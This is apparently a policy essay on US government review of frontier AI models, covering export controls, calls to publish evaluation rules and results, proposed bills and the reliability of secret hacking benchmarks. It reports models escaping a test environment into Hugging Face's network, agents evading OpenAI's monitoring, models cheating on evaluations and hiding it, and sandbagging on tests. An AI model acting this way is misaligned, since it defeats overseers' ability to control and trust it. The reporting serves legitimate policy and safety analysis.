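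The government is also a large customer. An agency could refuse to buy from a developer that skipped the voluntary tests, so the developer would have to take them or lose the contract. Jessica Tillipman warned of this in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). The order's disclaimer does not prevent agencies from setting such a condition. A contract dispute had already led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February.

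The choice of trusted partners gives officials influence over a developer's customers as well. Suppose two banks want a new model that can find flaws in their software, and the government accepts only one of them as a partner. The other bank's software would stay exposed for weeks longer, and that bank would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government. In Conner's more partisan example, the administration lets the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election and keeps it from the Democrats. No published rule would forbid this, though nobody has reported anything of the kind.

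The secret threshold also puts less visible pressure on developers. A developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government, which reveals what it is building and roughly when it hopes to release it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that officials would use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions, and noted that they could widen its scope without telling the public. The burden would probably fall hardest on small companies, which cannot keep a team of engineers in Washington. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised much of the order on the day Trump signed it, but warned in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the process could favour established firms.

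### Coercion or cooperation in an emergency

Anthropic was coerced, since it received a legal order backed by penalties and complied while saying that it disagreed. However, the order looks more like a product recall than a refused licence, because it came after the release and under a different law. If the government had already had a licensing system, it would presumably have stopped Fable 5 before 9 June, but by the company's account the government raised no objection.

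The episode changed what other companies could expect. Axios paraphrased an administration official as saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to "go through" the administration. A person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and said that companies "will not screw with the White House". Officials also told Fox Business that they had warned Anthropic its release would be the first test case for the order, and that the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. They meant this as a defence of the government, but it also implies that a company that engages too little with a voluntary programme may have its product banned.

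The GPT-5.6 case is less clear. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and it very likely did. But no published document or named witness shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, and staged releases were not unusual by then. Anthropic had voluntarily held back Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI had restricted an earlier cybersecurity model to vetted partners. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted 13 days. According to Digital Today, an official had said that the government had no plan to extend the controls to other companies.

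Both episodes took place before the August framework existed, as OpenAI pointed out when it called its limited preview a short-term step. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. On this view, June was an emergency, and the companies now have a regular process. Critics can answer that the process is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restrains officials better than they restrained themselves in June.

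The evidence supports a narrower claim than Conner's. The government has shown that it will force a model off the market, and a senior official has apparently linked that power to the voluntary pathway. But the government has not yet shown that it would punish a company merely for declining a review. Developers may still treat the request as an order because none of them will want to risk being punished.

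### Legal authority and the lack of an appeal

Officials reply that section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, which is true of the order, but Lutnick relied on other legal authority. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for the worry about foreign spies, given what the models can do, but says the firm knows of no precedent for using that regulation against every foreigner in the world.

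It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But customers of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

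The department's best reply is probably that a foreign rival could copy a model through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a particular model output might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no such item.

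Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argues that the department exceeded its authority and that the model and its outputs are "informational materials", a category that Congress protected from sanctions on free-speech grounds. But that protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick used.

A direct First Amendment claim might go further. When officials want to approve speech in advance, American courts generally require clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a judge. A secret threshold would be hard to defend as a clear standard. Ball considers the First Amendment questions the most important in AI law. Mowshowitz doubts that judges will go so far, because the government already regulates many things that are speech in the same sense. He also predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use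 models, it would restrict their training instead.

Another gap is that OpenAI had no decision to appeal, because it had agreed to a request. On 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what notice, chance to rebut the evidence and right of appeal a company would have. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to change a model and raise export controls as the alternative. Concern about the controls was bipartisan. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had joined a House letter in June asking what analysis preceded the controls, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

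The later accord between the White House and the leading developers did not fill this gap. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of the accord's flexibility but finds that it leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) which models the August framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

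### What would settle the question

The clearest test of whether review is still voluntary would be a developer declining it, releasing a model above the threshold and suffering no penalty. Outsiders know neither the threshold nor which companies take part, so they might not recognise such a case unless the developer announced it. A release by a company on good terms with the White House would prove less than one by Anthropic. Another good test would be a company taking part, hearing an objection and releasing its model anyway.

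A letter or meeting record showing that an official made a release conditional on a change to the model would support the critics. OpenAI's "many changes" are the obvious place to look for such evidence. The senators asked how officials record such demands under the public records laws, and a full answer would show whether anyone wrote them down. The lawsuit may reveal less, because a court could decide that the case ended when the department lifted the controls.

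## The case for published and binding evaluation

Other critics think the arrangement is too weak to stop a dangerous model and too secret for outsiders to judge. People often conflate four demands: that the government publish its rules, publish its results, make testing compulsory, and let independent outsiders check the work. Someone can want one of these without the others. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, and they asked only that the government publish its rules. Conner's think tank also signed, although Conner's main worry is that officials already have too much power.

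### Publishing the rules

The signatories accepted that the government might need to keep parts of the framework secret, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and encourages the large ones to shape the rules in their favour. Their concern has some basis, since three of the largest had already edited the draft, although a White House official told Politico that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, as Fortune reported.

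Accounts of the 4 August meeting differ. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cited sources who said "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if a few small companies attended and most heard nothing. Either way, start-ups that were not invited cannot read the official framework, because the White House has not published it.

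Others have asked for the rules more formally. In a 3 August letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, five Democratic senators asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is too risky. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, Ashley Gold reported. A critic in Tech Policy Press contrasted the order with government drug approval and car safety checks, where agencies use some mixture of published criteria, public comment and records that a court can examine.

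Officials have not explained the secrecy beyond saying that an unclassified document need not be public. They could reasonably argue that a foreign intelligence service might learn from a published pass mark which abilities Washington considers dangerous, and that a developer could train its model to perform just below that mark. But this only justifies hiding the pass mark and the test questions. The government could still publish which developers the framework covers, how long each step takes and how a company can challenge a decision.

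The case for publication is even easier to make for the criteria used to choose trusted partners. The order sets none, so a water utility cannot tell whether it would qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST write and publish the criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. Because the criteria would concern an organisation's function, publishing them would reveal nothing about how the government tests models. It would also make favouritism of the kind Conner fears easier to spot.

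### Publishing the results

Even if the rules were published, outsiders still could not tell how well officials applied them. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the policy research group AI Now Institute, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Ibrahim added that "we wouldn't know" if a company were building something harmful and the government knew about it.

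Officials could publish their evaluations once a model is on sale. The main argument against publishing is that companies share more when they trust the government to keep information confidential, but most of this concern no longer applies after release. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025, when the Trump administration directed it to do so in its AI Action Plan.

CAISI published its first such report on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The American lead was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce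 Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The result may well have been right, but the government plainly had an interest in American models coming out ahead.

CAISI's later work is less open to that suspicion. Before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks so that it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. It also checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. DeepSeek's figures put the model about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, put the gap at about eight months.

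CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. These scores cover science and mathematics as well as hacking. On hacking puzzles alone, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

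The government needs little from a developer to test a model whose weights are public. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Beijing company's model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for each, and awards points for how powerful an exploit the model can build. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused when testers simply asked it to build exploits.

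CAISI can also work quickly. With the British institute, it tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a cyber range with a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

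These reports weaken the case for keeping every result secret. They contain hacking scores for American models too, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never put on general sale. Two date from July, after officials had reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports.

They are a weaker example for testing without consent. For the American models, CAISI used versions with some of the safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot get. If a company refused to cooperate, the government could buy the same access as any other customer, but it would then learn more about the model's refusals than about its abilities. The government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but by the time it finishes, anyone who wants the model may already have a copy.

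### Models that the framework misses

The argument for compulsory testing is that a voluntary programme tests only the models of companies that choose to take part. Roll Call (2026) reports that officials considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea. How much a legal duty would add depends on what the current framework misses.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which is its most obvious gap. In July 2026 the British institute found that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute treated the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it came from a small number of simulated networks. It also thought its tests might slightly underrate the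 open models because it had not tuned its set-up for them, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) noted. The institute acknowledged that open models have benefits such as privacy, lower cost and independence from the provider, but warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The framework also reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models. Suppose a closed American model crosses the classified threshold in January and goes through a review. On the British figures, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear between May and August. The framework would not cover it, both because its weights are open and because it would no longer be state of the art. The state-of-the-art requirement would also exempt a closed model from a less advanced American company, even if it could do everything that had worried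 officials in January.

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The only delay before release was therefore one Z.ai chose.

The gap between GLM-5.3 and the American models varies by test. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. NIST put it about four months behind. The security firm Irregular found a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A joint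 report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

Companies also use their own models long before they release them. The order does not require them to tell the government about models in development, and the 30 days of access come just before a planned release. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for a year without the government testing it. Models can also cause harm before release. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's network.

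A legal duty would close some of these gaps better than others. Congress could require American companies to submit models they use only internally and dangerous models that are no longer the best. It could also restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. But it could not make Z.ai submit a model before releasing it in Beijing, and no law can recall weights people have already downloaded.

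Opponents of binding rules can also argue that heavier regulation at home would push customers towards those same Chinese models. The five senators, who shared some of this worry, pointed out that one Chinese developer's stock price roughly doubled after the export controls on Anthropic. They also noted that the company OpenAI's models had broken into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models kept refusing to help. But the senators blamed unpredictable, secret decisions rather than regulation as such, and they wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

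The shortage of testers is a harder problem. If a law required tests that the government could not staff, companies would either wait or receive a superficial check. A superficial check with legal force might be worse than none because people would trust it.

### Letting outsiders check

Liu also proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit bodies that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Under the order, the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside could catch a mistake. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and they already have secure buildings and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they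 do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

These centres do not rely on AI companies for money, so they have no reason to please them. But they work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch a technical error, but would find it harder to challenge a decision that their main customer badly wanted. The public would also have to trust their findings, since the work would stay classified. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, and the order allows at most 30 days.

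On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They would monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have an independent board committee make sure the problems get fixed. The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it covers internal models that the order can miss. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

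On 3 December, the companies set the end of the month as their deadline for having the internal team and the auditor in place and announcing a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then, CNA reported. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested.

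Two of the signatories had already begun to give outside evaluators access. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

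Access like this can reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Before the November agreements, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since started to monitor these runs for its most capable models. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and researchers who publish something embarrassing might get less access next time.

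### What each proposal would compel

By early December, three bills in Congress proposed replacing invitations and promises with legal duties, but none had become law. The table compares the bills with the voluntary arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a developer must do | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Nothing; it may offer a covered model for up to 30 days | Federal officials, in private | Nobody, under the order itself |
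| White House accord | Nothing in law; it has promised controls, an audit and board oversight | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| Embedded assessors | Nothing in law; the terms depend on each agreement | METR at Anthropic; four organisations at OpenAI | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review | Private organisations with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
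| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Let in government evaluators and accept liability for unintended harm to others | Government evaluators inside the company | The regulator |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Industry critics attacked its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The two representatives introduced the safety provisions separately in July. That version would let the government license outside assessors and impose civil or criminal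 penalties on noncompliant companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it is now the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

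Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases because it would create an actual licence. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current approach official. It could therefore satisfy critics like Conner, who object that officials exercise this power without a statute, while confirming the fears of people who oppose any licensing.

Outside auditing may be the easiest of the four demands to turn into law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told an industry meeting in September that the large developers and the safety advocates already supported both auditing and disclosure, Saxena reported. He also complained that no serious AI bill had reached the House floor.

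The SAFE AI Act would go beyond auditing and let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones about a year before those measures begin.

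## Whether a secret benchmark measures better than a public one

Supporters of the classified benchmark argue that developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Researchers have measured how much public questions inflate scores. But a secret test can also contain mistakes, and fewer people can notice them.

### How much public tasks inflate scores

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet. A developer can also train a model to the test, using tasks very similar to those in the benchmark, which may raise its score without making it much better at anything else.

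Hacking benchmarks are particularly easy to contaminate. Many reuse tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text called the flag. Afterwards, players post their solutions online. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes how benchmark builders try to limit contamination by choosing recent contests and planting "canary strings", unique text that helps reveal whether a model has trained on the benchmark. Choosing recent contests only helps for a short time, because later models may have trained on the posted solutions.

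*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared a public benchmark of old contest tasks with five live contests in 2025, whose tasks were new to everyone. Each of three models had up to three attempts at a task, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. On average, the models solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones. The new tasks may have been harder, although ratings from a website that tracks contests suggest the two sets were broadly comparable. The researchers also told two of the models not to use anything they already knew about a task, and success on the old benchmark fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Memory of the tasks probably explains part of that drop, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

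Those models were far weaker than the ones that now worry governments, but the problem remains. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws that CAISI had used on GLM-5.2, while OpenAI's previous best model scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still did much better than the older model on this version. Contamination therefore does not explain all of Astra's lead, but a perfect score on the old test is now weak evidence of how good the model is.

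Some researchers have looked for contamination in hacking tests and found little. *PentestEval* (2025) compared models' results on flaws published before their training data ended with their results on later or unpublished flaws, and found that they did not consistently do better on the older ones. But its tasks supplied the relevant information about each flaw, so remembering that information from training would have helped less.

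Contamination matters less for ranking models than for judging one model against a fixed threshold. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four general benchmarks and again on paraphrased versions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Lee and colleagues also found that their three models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks. But when other researchers deliberately trained small models on the test questions, those models gained an average of about 19 percentage points on the original wording.

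The order depends on an absolute score, because a model is either above the threshold or below it. Suppose the threshold is 50% of the tasks. A model that can really solve 40%, but was trained on enough of the tasks to gain 19 points, would score 59% and count as covered.

That mistake would be a false alarm, which is less serious than missing a dangerous model. Developers usually want high scores, but a developer hoping to avoid a review would want a low one, and could train its model to fail tasks it recognised. Secrecy makes this harder, which is probably the best measurement argument for a classified test. The usual worry about leaderboards is instead that scores are too high.

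### What holding back the tasks cannot fix

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which an answer can reach a model. Keeping the tasks secret blocks only the route in which the task itself gets into the training data.

Suppose the NSA writes a secret task about a known flaw in a file server. The model has never seen the task, but its training data may include the public warning about the flaw, the patch, and a blog post with a working exploit. Angulo and colleagues consider this problem endemic in fields such as cybersecurity, where test writers work from public documents. The NSA could instead use a flaw that only it knows about, which would give its benchmark an advantage over a public one until the software's maker announced the flaw. Models that finished training after the announcement could have learned about it. Even a completely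 new task can follow such a common pattern that the model can apply a standard recipe.

Models can also find answers during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old contest tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 the agent had copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag. A secret benchmark should have no answers online to copy, but testers can still leave one where a model can find it. CAISI discovered that models had found a flag that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file for Cybench, a public set of contest tasks.

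Secrecy also prevents attackers from learning from the tasks. A published task may come with a vulnerable program and a worked solution, but if the flaw is old and has a patch, attackers gain little that they could not find elsewhere. The record of a test run can be more dangerous than the task. While working on OpenAI's new set of Chrome flaws, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. Publishing the full record that day would have given both to attackers before the maintainers could fix them. This is a good reason to withhold tasks and test records until patches are in place, but not to withhold the scores.

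### Faults that outsiders cannot find

Faults can survive careful review. To create SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 benchmark of real software bugs, OpenAI had three engineers check every candidate task and kept 500. It later re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably, with at least six engineers reviewing each. Of these tasks, 59.4% had serious faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one task, the hidden grading code called a function by a name that the instructions never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name failed. Faults like this lower scores, so in a hacking test they could make a dangerous model look harmless.

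Anyone can look for faults in a public benchmark, and several groups have found some. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 210 tasks in their public benchmark had missing files, faulty set-ups or other defects. Users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that models could look up the actual fix in the software's version history, which led CAISI to check its own records for the same thing. Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that agents can exploit the software that runs and scores a benchmark. R&D World reported that Wang has also published a scanner for such weaknesses.

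Private government tests have faults too. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe one in CAISI's non-public version of CVE-Bench, where each task is to exploit a known software flaw. In one task the model had to use the flaw to make a server stop responding, but the grading software checked only whether the server had stopped. GPT-4o passed by flooding the server with random data until it crashed. At least 4.8% of runs on this benchmark succeeded through such tricks, which CAISI found with a tool it built to search records of old tests. Meanwhile, the developers of the public version had released fixes for loopholes that let models cheat.

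The British institute had similar trouble with a hacking task that it accidentally made impossible to solve. The model under test tried to get into the institute's own systems and set off a security alert, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute also searched its records for cheating, which it defines as breaking a task's rules or exceeding its scope, whatever the reason. All five models it checked had tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often did not admit it when asked, so the institute reads the records by hand before it publishes a score.

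Both agencies found faults in their own tests and told the public, so careful staff can improve a secret benchmark. But if the NSA's staff miss a fault, nobody outside can rerun the test and find it. A company that never saw the record of the run could not object that its model had only crashed a server.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the secret tasks resemble real attacks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that success on isolated contest puzzles may not carry over to real networks, where an attacker has to find a target, combine several exploits and avoid the defenders. The NSA knows a great deal about real attacks, so its tasks may well be more realistic than public ones. It could provide evidence of this without revealing any tasks by publishing how many machines its simulated networks contain and whether anyone defends them.

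### Whether models can recognise a test

Keeping tasks secret does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, an ability *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls evaluation awareness. Researchers measure it by showing a model records of tests and of real use and asking it to tell them apart. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In an earlier study of nine leading models, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work, the category that includes most hacking tests. Open models do worse. The best one in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) scored 0.714, and training a model to follow instructions made more difference than making it larger.

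Other researchers count how often a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported in 2025 that the model called out the testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time. A year later, Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The tests were different, so these figures do not establish a trend. But OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra compares two models from the same family and reports more signs of awareness in the newer one. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

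Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better in a safety test. In a capability test, the worry is that the model will do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, but there is less evidence for this. Studies reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and that the awareness they express has only a limited effect on their behavior.

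GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the most likely explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and was "effectively sandbagging". However, Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements in biology. Outside testers also disagreed about hacking. The British institute placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Different tasks could explain the disagreement as easily as sandbagging could, and none of these results shows how much test awareness lowered the model's scores.

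A high score is more trustworthy than a low one, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot fake a working exploit, as long as somebody checks that it did not cheat or remember the answer. To check a low score, testers could borrow a method Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. If the same treatment raised a hacking score, the original score was probably too low. The government would need the developer's help, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

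### Keeping the tasks secret and showing the rest

Testers can keep the test questions secret and still publish the results. On 24 July 2026 NIST launched a testbed called AI Technology Evaluation, which runs volunteers' models on sequestered data, which the developers never see. Outside organisations can supply the data and the tasks. NIST plans to publish each model's name, dataset, task, score and a measure of uncertainty. The first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video; none covers hacking. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on these few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The testbed protects its data as sensitive but unclassified, so the NSA's tasks would need a more secure version.

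A harder problem is that the government and the developer want to hide the tasks and the model from each other. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for joint computing between organisations that do not share their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security as one reason to keep a benchmark confidential. In the strictest arrangement, the two sides would load the tasks and the model into a protected computer, run a program they had both approved, and receive only the score. But CAISI discovered cheating by reading records of what the models had done, and those records reveal both the tasks and how the model works. The two sides would have to agree on who could read them.

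The simplest option is to publish the method and the results but withhold the tasks. CAISI did much of this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on unpublished benchmarks. It has also asked for public comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Angulo and colleagues offer a short form for reporting a score, which covers the kinds of task, the effort put into elicitation, the precautions against contamination and whether the testers have refreshed the tasks. The NSA could fill in most of this form without revealing any of the tasks.

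Few testers disclose this much. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents and found that only 13% reported the elicitation budget. The people coding the documents often disagreed, so the figure is approximate.

A benchmark can also be part public and part secret, but the secret part then has fewer tasks and gives a noisier score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models the noise as inversely proportional to the square root of the share of tasks kept secret, so a score based on a quarter of the tasks is twice as noisy as one based on all of them.

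None of these designs lets an independent expert look at a classified task. Outside reviewers with security clearances could, which is how Mingyan Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres could improve measurement. The reviewers could solve a sample of tasks, read the records of test runs, and publish the share of tasks that were faulty. The work would be slow if done properly, since OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to find faults that its earlier three-person reviews had missed.

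### What would settle the dispute

The government could run many models on both the secret benchmark and a public one, and publish how closely the scores agree. *GIM* (2026) did this for a general reasoning benchmark with a public half and a private half. Across 47 model configurations, scores on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public half. If hacking scores agreed as closely, the secret benchmark would add little to the ranking of models, and officials could state roughly what public score corresponds to the threshold.

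The comparison should focus on models near the threshold. When a group includes both very weak and very strong models, almost any two sensible tests will rank them similarly, even if the tests give different results for which of the strongest models is dangerous.

If the secret and public scores disagreed, the secret tasks might be more realistic, or they might be faulty. To find out, officials could check which score better predicted results outside both tests, such as how many new flaws a model finds in real software or how far it gets in an authorised attack on a real network. If the secret score were clearly the better predictor, that would be the strongest evidence yet for keeping the benchmark classified. The government may already have some of the data, because CAISI has published ExploitBench scores for several American models and the NSA has used Mythos against military networks.

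## How many test runs a verdict needs

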